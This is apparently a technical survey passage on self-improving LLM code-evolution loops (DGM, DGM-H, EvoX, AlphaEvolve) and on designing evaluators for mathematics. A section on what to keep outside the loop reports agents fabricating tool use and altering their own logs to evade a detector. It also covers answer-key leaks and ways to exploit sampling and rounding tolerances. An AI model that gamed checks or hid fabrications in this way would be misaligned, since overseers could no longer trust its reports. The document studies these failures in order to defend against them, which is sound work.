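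In *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the loop's program for packing circles starts from a hexagonal lattice and then runs a standard optimiser to adjust the layout. Its program for an inequality problem represents a function by 1,024 values and uses gradients to improve them all at once. A model would be unlikely to find good values by writing them out one by one.

However, every evaluation now includes a search, so it takes longer, its result depends on the time limit, and a program with random starting points may beat its parent by luck. The evaluator should recompute the score from the solution the program returns and never accept a score the program reports. It should also save that solution, because it remains valid even if the program never finds it again.

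For a single problem in mathematics or engineering, these two choices are the natural place to start.

### Letting the loop change its search procedure

FunSearch and DGM choose parents by rules that people wrote, while EvoX also evolves the rule. Its search strategy is Python code that picks a parent, other candidates to show the model as inspiration, and the kind of edit to request. It can request a small refinement, a structural redesign or an edit of any kind.

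An inner loop evolves solutions, and an outer loop replaces the strategy when progress stops:

1. The inner loop runs for a window of 10% of the budget, which is ten candidates in a run of 100.
2. EvoX compares the best score before and after the window. If the gain reaches a threshold, the strategy stays.
3. Otherwise, GPT-5 rewrites a strategy that did well earlier. Its prompt includes a summary of the archive, such as the spread of scores, the time since the last improvement and how often each parent has been used.
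4. EvoX checks the new code and switches to it. If several attempts fail the check, the old strategy stays. The archive of solutions carries over either way.

A strategy has no score of its own, so EvoX judges it by the progress made during its window:

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W

Here s_start and s_end are the best scores before and after the window, and W is the number of candidates in it. The logarithm gives more weight to gains from a higher starting score, so a gain of 0.05 counts about 31% more from 0.7 than from 0.5. But if s_start is 0, the logarithm is also 0, and the strategy gets no credit for even a large gain. Rescaling the scores so that they start above zero avoids this problem.

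One task was to write a program that filters a noisy signal, with a score that balanced four goals, including smoothness and low delay. EvoX started by drawing parents at random. After 20 candidates it switched to refining the best program, which barely helped. After 40 it began to pair a parent strong on one goal with an example strong on another, and the score rose by 0.119. Later strategies favoured rarely used parents and major redesigns, which added 0.056, and then small refinements, which added 0.022. The final score was 34.1% higher than that of a run that drew parents at random throughout.

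The wider results also favour changing the strategy, though often by small margins. Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 14 mathematics and computer-systems tasks with two language models. Its average over three runs beat fixed random sampling in 26 of the 28 comparisons. On a problem about spreading points so that no three form a small triangle, EvoX passed a score of 0.031 for less than $1 in model costs. Two established systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, needed $7.60 and $15.40. A third, GEPA, also needed less than $1 but levelled off sooner.

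With GPT-5, random sampling matched or beat all three of those systems on four of the six systems tasks, despite their more elaborate rules. It takes only a few lines of code, so it is worth trying first. EvoX's lead over the other systems is uncertain in places. Its average on the signal task with GPT-5 is 0.711 in the main results but 0.658 in the appendix, and GEPA's 0.689 lies between the two.

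*SeaEvo* (2026) changes a different part of the search procedure, the archive. Most archives store programs and scores, while SeaEvo's also records the strategies behind the programs in ordinary language. Adding this to existing systems improved results by an average of 20.6% across four systems tasks. In both cases, people still chose the evaluator and how to judge progress.

### Evolving the task agent

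A packing problem only needs to be solved once, but new software issues and papers keep arriving. For tasks with a steady supply of new cases, the loop can evolve an agent that may handle cases it has never seen. Measuring this requires testing each agent on many tasks, which makes runs slow. One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Automatically evolving the code around a model is not always worth the extra computing. *Dalek* cites a 2026 experiment in which it did not consistently beat simple test-time scaling, which means using more computing on each answer, for instance by making several attempts. Both methods had equal feedback and computing. The evolved code also generalised poorly to held-out tasks. So before evolving an agent, it makes sense to test how well the original does with the same resources.

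The part of such a loop that proposes edits can stay fixed. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) separates methods that can edit their improvement procedure from those that cannot. One of its examples, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, uses the history of earlier revisions to propose new ones, but its improvement procedure never changes. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" in a title therefore doesn't show that a system can change how it improves.

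People can also work out improvements to the fixed procedure themselves. *Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps DGM's focus on coding but bases edits on comparisons. Its editor may be given one agent's attempts at two tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead changes how the loop chooses parents.

### Why DGM stalls outside coding

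On coding tasks, DGM's agent is both the task agent and the meta agent. To judge papers or design rewards for robots, DGM needs a separate task agent, while the coding agent remains as the meta agent that does the editing. The score then measures only the task agent, so improving an agent's meta agent can raise its descendants' scores but not its own.

The more immediate obstacle is the diagnosis step, whose prompt is written for software issues and asks for a plan to improve "the agent's coding ability". In the robotics task, a typical failure is a reward function that refers to a variable the simulator doesn't have. The diagnosis should recommend giving the task agent a list of valid variables, but the prompt steers it towards better coding tools.

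DGM cannot correct this because agents are not allowed to edit the diagnosis step. An agent can get better at carrying out its instructions but cannot improve the instructions themselves.

For the customised version, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt to include a description of the task, a report of the results and the code of both agents. This was enough to make DGM work on paper review and robotics, as the earlier figures showed. The fix took fairly little work, but someone who understands the new domain has to make it.

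### The hyperagent design

A hyperagent removes the need for that repair by putting the task agent and the meta agent in one editable program. Earlier systems also had editors that could edit themselves. *Dalek* describes STOP, whose improver first optimises other programs and then its own code. Average performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so self-editing can also make an editor worse. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another precursor, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which the best agent so far becomes the next editor. Like DGM, it works on coding.

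DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) runs DGM's loop with hyperagents in the archive. The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes a single model call and returns the answer. Its meta agent has tools for running shell commands and editing files, and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of turns remaining.

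The two loops differ only in how a parent, a, produces a child:

```
for each turn:
    for each parent a drawn from the archive:

        DGM:     instruction = InstrGen(a)
                 child = a.Modify(a, instruction)

        DGM-H:   child = a.Modify(a, archive)

        score = Evaluate(child, tasks)
        if the child works: add (child, score) to the archive
```

DGM-H drops InstrGen, the fixed diagnosis step, and gives the parent access to the whole archive, so the parent must work out for itself what to change. Modify is part of the parent's own code. If a parent rewrites it, the child uses the new version to produce the next generation.

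The loop can change prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling, how the program reads a model's answers, and the number and order of model calls. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of turns or, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents. Each turn also has a time limit.

Some of the resulting meta agents had features that nobody had asked for. They kept a record of scores across generations and wrote notes about what had worked. One also planned around the number of turns left, considering changes to the agent's basic design when there were more than five and keeping to safe fixes when there were two or fewer.

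A loop that is allowed to edit its meta agent won't necessarily do so. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) ran the hyperagent system on a task called Combat and found that none of the 80 changes the system kept affected the meta level. The resulting agent still scored 1.433 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.751 for DeepSeek Harness, an existing agent framework. In variants that explicitly allowed the improver to change itself, 20.5% to 45.2% of the kept changes were at the meta level. Crediting a gain to a better meta agent therefore requires checking the change history first.

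On coding, where DGM's design already fits the task, the extra freedom brought no clear benefit. DGM-H rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, and the original DGM rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The editing in a 100-turn run uses about 33 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Evaluation on paper review and robotics adds about 51 million. Evolved agents may make more model calls per turn than simpler ones, so runs with the same number of turns may use different amounts of computing.

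### Results on designing rewards for a robot

The robotics experiment uses a simulated four-legged robot. An agent reads a description of the desired behaviour and writes a reward function. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot with that function, and the evaluator measures what the robot does.

During the run, the robotics task was always to walk forward at a target speed. The held-out task was to raise the torso as high as possible, so a reward for walking was no use. The obvious reward, the torso's height, trains the robot to stand as tall as it can. Jumping scores higher, but the robot has to lower its body first, so a good reward function must encourage that movement even though it briefly reduces the score.

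Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 turns, with paper review and robotics in the same run. These are the medians on the held-out robotics task, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0–0.090 |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.348 | 0.305–0.385 |
| DGM-H | 0.372 | 0.355–0.436 |
| DGM-H, starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.213 | 0.180–0.348 |
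| DGM-H, no archive | 0.116 | 0.0–0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0.060. DGM-H's lead was statistically significant over the original DGM and both reduced versions, but not over the customised DGM. The test compares pairs of runs, and in its exact form, five pairs can reach p < 0.05 only if the same method wins every pair. The result therefore doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, since losing a single pair would be enough for DGM-H to miss significance.

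The customised DGM's median score of 0.348 is also the score for standing tall under the obvious reward. Its agents often got stuck on that solution, while DGM-H's agents almost always produced a jump. This difference in behaviour is clearer than the 0.024 difference in score, though it comes from one robot and one held-out task.

The original DGM's zero is harder to interpret because an agent had to pass a short first test in both domains before it got a full evaluation in either. The starting agent gave its verdicts on papers in a format the evaluator could not parse, and any descendant with the same fault would have failed that test however good its robot rewards were. The zero may therefore be partly due to failures in paper review.

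The run with the fixed meta agent shows that an evolving meta agent beats a bare instruction to modify the code. The customised DGM is a harder comparison because a person wrote advice for its editor, but DGM-H matched it without that help. Writing a good diagnosis prompt is therefore a reasonable first choice for a single domain that somebody understands well. DGM-H is more useful when nobody knows what advice the editor needs, or when writing it for every new domain would take too long.

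### Does the ability to improve carry over?

A meta agent that has learned something general about improving agents should also help on a task it has never encountered. Zhang and colleagues tested this by moving agents from the paper-review and robotics runs to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. A grader is given the problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its marks that match those of human experts.

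They measured the benefit with improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new task agents, while M itself stays frozen. Then

imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of A

where the chosen agent is the one with the best score on a separate validation set. Choosing it by test score would count lucky results as improvement. Freezing M matters too, because otherwise the measure would mix M's initial skill with whatever it learned along the way.

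The agent moved from each earlier run was the one whose descendants had improved on it most, which was not necessarily the best scorer. Only agents with at least three descendants qualified. An agent's growth score is the average of its descendants' gains over it, with each gain multiplied by 0.6 for every generation separating the descendant from the agent. For example, if an agent at 0.40 has two children, at 0.50 and 0.40, and one grandchild at 0.60, its growth score is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.044.

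The table gives imp@50 for five runs in each condition, where only the parts named in the first column came from the earlier runs:

| Moved from the earlier runs | Five runs, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

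The meta agent accounts for nearly all the benefit, and it helped in every run. Agents from the customised DGM, transferred in the same way, had a median imp@50 of 0.0. Their earlier gains had depended on a prompt written for other tasks.

The gain of 0.630 is less impressive than it looks. The starting grader scored 0.0 because the evaluator could not read its answers, as happened with the starting paper reviewer. The underlying model may already have been able to grade well. By one evolved grader's estimate, about 35% of the solutions deserve full marks. If that is right, a program that gave every solution the full 7 points, in the correct format, would score about 0.35, so more than half of the gain could come from fixing the format and giving the same mark every time.

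Still, the original meta agent made little of that repair in 50 turns, while the transferred ones made it every time and went further. Some evolved meta agents read the earlier evaluation results before changing anything, which would expose such a fault quickly. This general skill is useful but modest, and a person could remove the need for it by giving the starting agent the right output format.

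A longer experiment let the meta agents keep changing. After 200 turns, DGM-H had a median test score of 0.640 (interval 0.550–0.720) when it started from transferred agents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) when it started from scratch. The difference, three marks on a test set of 100 solutions, was not significant. The transferred agents seem to have had a head start but did not end up clearly better.

The new task, grading, was also fairly close to paper review, one of the old tasks. In both, an agent reads a technical document and chooses from a short list of verdicts. Some meta agents had built tools for spotting lopsided verdicts in paper review, and these would be useful for grading too. Moving to a task with a different kind of output, such as scheduling, would be a stronger test, as would starting with an agent whose answers the evaluator can already read.

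### What to keep out of the loop's reach

A loop that may edit its evaluator can raise scores by weakening it, which is often easier than improving the agent. Scores in the archive would also stop being comparable, because a parent that scored 0.6 under an old evaluator might be better than one that scored 0.8 under a new one. The evaluator therefore needs to be protected from edits, and so does the task data, because the loop could otherwise make the tasks easier.

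Preventing the loop from rewriting the scoring code is not enough, as a side experiment with DGM shows. Zhang and colleagues asked DGM to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they had not, as in the fake test logs described earlier. The evaluator checked the agents' logs for signs of these false claims. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications but still fabricated tool use. It had changed its logging so that the evaluator had nothing to detect, despite instructions to leave that part alone. Another agent made real progress but scored 1.67 out of 2.

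Hiding the checking code from the agents during self-modification made this kind of cheating less common. But the check relied on records that the agents' own code produced, so an agent could defeat the check without changing the checking code. In any loop, the records that decide the score should come from code the agents can't edit. For tool use, the program that runs the tools should keep the log.

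File permissions or separate processes should enforce this boundary, because the model may not follow an instruction. EvoX, for instance, relies partly on its prompt, which tells the model that evaluation scores are read-only. It is safer to give the strategy code a copy of the scores and keep the originals elsewhere. Answers need protecting as well. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports an accidental answer-key leak in both Hyperagents and the original DGM, which had to be patched before further experiments. Such a leak can inflate scores without any change to the evaluator.

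Letting the loop rewrite its rule for choosing parents is less dangerous, because a bad rule wastes turns but does not falsify scores. Zhang and colleagues tried this with DGM-H, starting from random selection. In every run, the agents soon invented rules that balanced high-scoring parents against rarely chosen ones, much like the upper confidence bound method. The average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule written by hand, but none of the differences was significant.

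EvoX had more success with changing its search rule, probably in part because it judges each rule by the progress made while that rule was in use. In DGM-H's trial, the newest agent chose the parents but was scored only on paper review and robotics. An agent with an excellent selection rule and a mediocre task agent would therefore get a mediocre score. A loop that may rewrite its selection rule needs a separate measure of how well each rule works.

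## Building an evaluator for mathematics

A loop in mathematics can score constructions or formal proofs. A construction is an object such as a packing or a graph, and the evaluator checks it against the rules of the problem and then measures it. This gives the search a graded score, but someone has to write a new evaluator for every problem, and the search may exploit any mistake in it. A formal proof either passes a checker such as Lean or fails. Lean works for every theorem and is very hard to exploit, but a nearly finished proof gets no partial score.

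### From cap sets to the exponent of matrix multiplication

These loops first drew attention for the mathematical constructions they found. In 2023 FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions; the largest previously known had 496. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice uses.

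A program can check both results exactly. In a cap-set grid, any two points determine the third point on their line, so the evaluator computes the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs and checks that it is not in the set. The multiplication method is a table of coefficients that must satisfy 4,096 equations. If they all hold, the method works for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

Later work has improved on the matrix result. AlphaEvolve's method takes about n^2.79 steps when applied in blocks to large n-by-n matrices, and theorists already had impractical methods that took about n^2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Part of that proof shows that no method can have a smaller exponent, which a loop that only scores methods cannot prove.

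A single construction can settle a famous conjecture if it is a counterexample. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom mention that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that any polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

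### Search mode and generaliser mode

Whoever writes the evaluator for a construction first has to decide what a candidate is. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in what they call search mode. There, a candidate is a heuristic, a program that hunts for good objects. The evaluator treats each one as follows:

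1. It gives the heuristic the best object found so far.
2. It lets the heuristic run for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds.
3. It checks and measures the best object that comes back, and this becomes the heuristic's score.

Search mode evolves heuristics rather than graphs because asking a language model for a new graph takes far more compute than changing one edge of an old one. A loop that evolved graphs directly would therefore do worse than an ordinary local search that tries millions of them. In search mode, one model call instead produces a heuristic that can try millions of graphs.

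Because each heuristic starts from the current best object, the loop tends to favour broad searches early and fine adjustments later. The final object may result from a chain of heuristics, so running the last one from scratch may not reproduce it. Scores also depend on the starting object. A heuristic that moves the best value from 0.949 to 0.950 gets a higher score than an earlier one that moved it from 0.80 to 0.94, though the earlier one was probably the better program. Rerunning a few heuristics from the same starting object gives a fairer comparison.

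Generaliser mode asks for more. The candidate is a program that builds an object for any size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. One of the problems concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make such a set as small as possible in a grid where each coordinate takes p values, with p prime. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a construction with

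p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which works whenever p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the gain is only in the small remainder.

A good average over many primes doesn't prove that a construction works for all of them. The mathematicians therefore passed it to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes at several primes, and then AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, formalised the proof. This procedure didn't work in four dimensions, where the sizes depended on elliptic curves and there was no exact formula to compare with the data. The proof was also too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

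They also found that candidates generalised better when the prompt showed earlier solutions only for small n. AlphaEvolve was apparently more likely to find a pattern when it had less to copy.

### What happened on the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on several, including the inequality described earlier, where better functions lower the upper bound on a constant C. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve lowered this bound from about 1.5098 to 1.5032 with a function made of 600 flat steps.

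On some problems AlphaEvolve failed to reach results already in the literature. It struggled most when the score did not change smoothly enough for small improvements to show up. The mathematicians found it best at combining standard ideas that nobody had yet had time to combine in the right way, and thought it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They also accept that conventional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements. For example, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) used a standard solver to raise the best sum of radii for 32 circles in a square from 2.93794 to 2.93957.

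The user's knowledge made a large difference. One problem was to construct a Nikodym set, which is closely related to a Kakeya set, that leaves out as many of the q² points of a plane as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found constructions that left out a number of points that grew like q log q. When the user stated in the prompt that a number close to q^1.5 was possible, it soon found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full number. Anyone judging a claim about such a loop should therefore read the prompt as well as the evaluator.

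On easy problems, the models differed less in performance than in price. The mathematicians ran the inequality problem 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, it was roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the published bound for a few dollars in total. On Nikodym sets, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed cheap and expensive ones, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

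AlphaEvolve passed the published bound much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with two, but it needed more model calls to do so. The averages are noisy, and the one for 20 threads comes from only ten runs.

### Conditions that hold everywhere

The positivity exploit from this study, in which a function dips below zero between the sample points, is easy to reproduce. If the evaluator samples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, cos(20πx) equals 1 at every sample and −1 halfway between samples. A grid 100 times finer would reject that function but still accept cos(2000πx).

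The most reliable repair is to restrict candidates to functions for which a finite check is complete. For the inequality, the evaluator can accept only step functions with n equal steps and heights h₁ to hₙ. Such a function is non-negative exactly when all its heights are. Its integral against its own reflection, the left-hand side of the inequality, is a straight line between neighbouring grid points, so the maximum must lie at a grid point. The ceiling on C is then

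2n × max over k of (sum of hᵢhⱼ with i + j = k) / (h₁ + … + hₙ)²

If all the heights are equal, this gives 2. With whole-number heights, a computer can work out the formula without any rounding.

When restricting the candidates would exclude too much, the evaluator can require a safety margin instead. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of x, and the samples are a distance δ apart. Every point is then within δ/2 of a sample, so if f is at least Lδ/2 at every sample, it is never negative. L has to come from a proof or from the permitted form of the function, because an estimate based on the samples could miss steeper changes between them.

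Gaps can also arise from the information a candidate can access. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry. Mathematicians repair singularities, which are sharp points and crossings in a shape, by repeating an operation called blowing up. To show that this process eventually stops, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each singularity a rank that falls as the process continues. Bérczi's evaluator simulated the process on a list of test singularities and counted the cases where the rank did not fall within the permitted delay.

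In early runs, some candidates read the number of steps from a by-product of each blow-up. A function that counts down with each step always decreases, but it contains no information about the singularity. Bérczi limited the input to a fixed list of features and required identical inputs to produce identical outputs. The requirement for identical outputs blocks hidden memory and random numbers, but it would not block a step counter among the features, so the fixed list is needed too.

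Perfect scores sometimes meant only that the tests were too easy. One ranking function had no violations on 71 singularities, but Bérczi found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. Bérczi then built a harder list of 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new function with no violations on that list. The new result still supports only a conjecture about a restricted family.

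The later candidates also had to use discrete ranks. A real-valued rank can fall forever without reaching zero, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so its fall doesn't show that the process ends. The whole project took about eleven experiments, and Bérczi spent more time refining the evaluator and its tests than tuning the model.

### An evaluator for 26 circles

Packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 is a common test for these loops, and its evaluator fits on one screen. The circles may have different sizes, and the aim is to maximise the sum of their radii. A candidate program returns 26 triples (x, y, r), each giving a circle's centre and radius.

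Each circle must stay inside four walls, which gives 4 × 26 = 104 checks:

r ≤ x, r ≤ 1 − x, r ≤ y, r ≤ 1 − y

No two circles may overlap, which gives 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 more:

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

Comparing squares avoids a square root, so every one of the 429 checks needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If the coordinates are decimals, a program can treat them as fractions and never round. In Python:

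```
from fractions import Fraction

def evaluate(rows):
    c = [[Fraction(v) for v in row] for row in rows]
    if len(c) != 26:
        return None
    for x, y, r in c:
        if r <= 0 or r > min(x, 1 - x, y, 1 - y):
            return None
    for i in range(26):
        for j in range(i):
            dx, dy = c[i][0] - c[j][0], c[i][1] - c[j][1]
            if dx*dx + dy*dy < (c[i][2] + c[j][2])**2:
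                return None
    return sum(r for x, y, r in c)
```

The evaluator must check the number of circles separately, because a 27th circle in any gap would raise the sum. Using fractions prevents a subtler exploit involving NaN ("not a number"), a special floating-point value. Any less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects circles when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii would accept NaN values. Python raises an error when converting NaN to a fraction, and the loop can score that candidate as a failure.

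*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a packing, with each number written to 50 decimal places, that passes all 429 checks in exact arithmetic. Its radii sum to 2.635983084917…, which agrees with the best entry in Packomania, an online catalogue of packings. Agarwal also proves that the sum cannot exceed 2.716919756… for any packing, so the most it could improve is about 3%.

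If a candidate scores above a proven ceiling, the evaluator has a bug, and someone should stop the run before other candidates inherit the exploit. Even without Agarwal's proof, the area of the unit square gives a ceiling. The areas of the 26 circles cannot add up to more than 1, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.877.

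### How a rounding tolerance makes a false record

Numerical optimisers push circles until they touch, and rounding can leave them overlapping slightly. Some evaluators tolerate small overlaps to avoid rejecting such packings. But if an evaluator ignores overlaps up to τ, a program can take any valid packing and add τ/2 to every radius. Each pair then overlaps by no more than τ, and with 26 circles the sum of the radii rises by 13τ without any improvement in the packing. A tolerance of one millionth adds 0.000013 to the sum, which is more than the differences between recent records.

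Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, announced a new best solution for this problem after only 150 samples. *ThetaEvolve* compares the evaluators and gives the relevant figures, which can be set beside Agarwal's exact packing:

| Packing | Tolerance | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | none | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.0000001 | 2.635983283 |
| Agarwal | none, exact arithmetic | 2.635983085 |

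ShinkaEvolve's figure is 0.0000002 higher than the exact one. Its tolerance could raise the figure by as much as 0.0000013, which is enough to explain the difference. Lange and colleagues also reported a value measured with no tolerance, which is the one to compare with other records.

The evaluator can remove the false gain by shrinking the circles before it scores them. If no overlap with another circle or a wall exceeds ε, subtracting ε from every radius makes the packing valid and lowers the sum by 26ε. With a tolerance of 0.0000001, ShinkaEvolve's 2.635983283 would become 2.635980683, still well above AlphaEvolve's figure but below Agarwal's. The evaluator should then run the exact checks on the shrunken packing, since the subtraction may involve rounding.

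Subtracting the same amount from every radius shrinks some circles unnecessarily when only a few overlap. With the centres fixed, each check limits one radius or the sum of two, so a linear programme can find the best radii for those centres. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* also adjusts the radii with the centres fixed, and leaves a margin of 10⁻¹⁵ for rounding.

Setting the tolerance to zero does not make the arithmetic exact. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reprints the function that AlphaEvolve used to check circles. The function allows no overlap, but it uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶. These errors are harmless during a search but matter when records are nearly equal. *EvoDuet* (2026) reports an evolved program whose packing sums to 2.635983084918461, less than 10⁻¹² above Agarwal's. Only an exact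 check of the coordinates could show whether that is an improvement. The 429 checks are quick enough to run in exact arithmetic on every candidate.

A genuine record doesn't always show that evolution helped. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, beat ten Packomania records for between 101 and 114 circles on a home computer, for $27.72 in model costs. The checker allowed no overlap, shrank the circles slightly and shared no code with the solver. Packomania accepted the results. But the starting program had beaten all ten records before the model made any changes to it.

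The old records were weak. In the catalogue, the best entry for 102 circles had a lower sum than the one for 101, although adding a tiny circle to the 101 would have beaten it. Evolution then improved the packings further, raising the total over 12 problem sizes from 59.39 to 59.98. Nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost about $5. Running the starting program alone is a cheap way to find out how much of a record is due to the loop.

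### What Lean guarantees

Formal proofs already have an evaluator. Lean's guarantee that a theorem follows from the axioms rests on its kernel, a small program that checks every step of the proof. The guarantee is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and regardless of how many attempts failed first.

Checking proofs also takes much less time than writing them. *Eureka* (2026) describes a proof service in which a language model takes up 86% of the running time and Lean 9%. With an open-weight model that had no special training for the task, the service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalised problems from a university mathematics competition.

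The loop still has to make sure that what the kernel accepted is a proof of the right theorem. In AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for searching for formal proofs, markers show which parts of a file the agents may edit, and the theorem lies outside them. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, add a separate tool, SafeVerify, that compares the finished file with the original specification. An evaluator built on Lean should confirm that:

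- the theorem and the definitions it relies on are unchanged
- the proof contains no "sorry", a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a step without proof
- the proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms.

The last rule also affects the command native_decide, which runs compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel check it. *h1* (2026), a system for automated proving, disallowed the command and had to discard 35 previously accepted proofs. Those proofs may have been correct, but they required trust in much more software than the kernel.

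### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel does not check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant, and a loop makes this problem worse because any search tends to find the easy mistakes first. AlphaProof Nexus tried 353 formal statements of open problems and solved 9, or about 2.5%. If just 3% of the statements had contained an error that made them easy, it could have returned more proofs of flawed statements than of the intended problems.

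Two of the problem statements needed correcting because they referred to the "density" of a set of whole numbers. A set's natural density is the limit, as N grows, of its share of the numbers up to N. For some sets, this share keeps fluctuating and has no limit. Lower and upper density are the bottom and top of the range over which the share fluctuates in the long run. The agent first found proofs using natural density. The researchers then changed one statement to lower density and the other to upper density, and the agent solved the corrected versions as well.

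A statement can also be correct but address the wrong question. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. The agent settled it for real-valued functions, and only a message from Green made clear that he meant complex-valued ones. The researchers then used a numerical search to find a likely counterexample to the intended problem, and the agent proved that it was one. An approximate search for a construction combines well with a formal proof, because rounding errors in the search cannot make Lean accept a false result.

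People or programs can catch many such errors before the search begins. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to translate 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. Before trying a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the first few known terms of the sequence. This check catches a definition that is off by one place, but not a conjecture with "some" in place of "all", so people still reviewed the results.

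*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate agent for this review. The system turns whole research papers into Lean, and over a long run an agent may change an awkward statement into one it can prove. The reviewing agent compares the theorem as the researchers stated it, the written version in the file and the Lean version. It can report a mismatch but cannot edit anything, and large-scale proving starts only after it approves. In three runs, the system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. The same approach suits a self-improvement loop, because an agent that has spent hours on a proof is a poor judge of whether it still proves the intended theorem.

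A run can continue after an error is found. For example, the h1 system proved two conjectures in graph theory after people corrected their formal statements. The evaluator should also accept disproofs, as the evaluator in *OEIS Open* (2026) does, because an open conjecture may be false.

### Ranking incomplete proofs

A loop needs to choose parents long before any proof is complete, so it usually stores sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still contain sorries. Counting the sorries is as rough a measure as counting unproved assumptions. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their agents often moved the entire difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other sketches, the missing lemmas were supposedly known results that did not exist.

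AlphaProof Nexus instead has a cheaper language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare sketches. It reads seven at a time and ranks them by how clear the strategy is, how plausible the remaining steps are and how novel the approach is. The system converts many such rankings into a strength λ for each sketch, and then into a rating like those of chess players:

rating = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀ λ

A sketch with ten times the strength of another therefore rates 400 points higher, and under the rating model it is ten times as likely to come first in a comparison.

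To choose a parent, the system takes the 64 highest-rated sketches and rescales their ratings to a value q between 0 and 1. It then picks the one with the highest

q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

where v is the number of times it has already picked that sketch and V is the total for all 64. For example, suppose V is 100. A sketch with q = 0.9 and 20 earlier picks gets 0.995, while one with q = 0.5 and only two gets 1.167, so the weaker sketch goes next. If it goes twice without producing anything better, the stronger one overtakes it.

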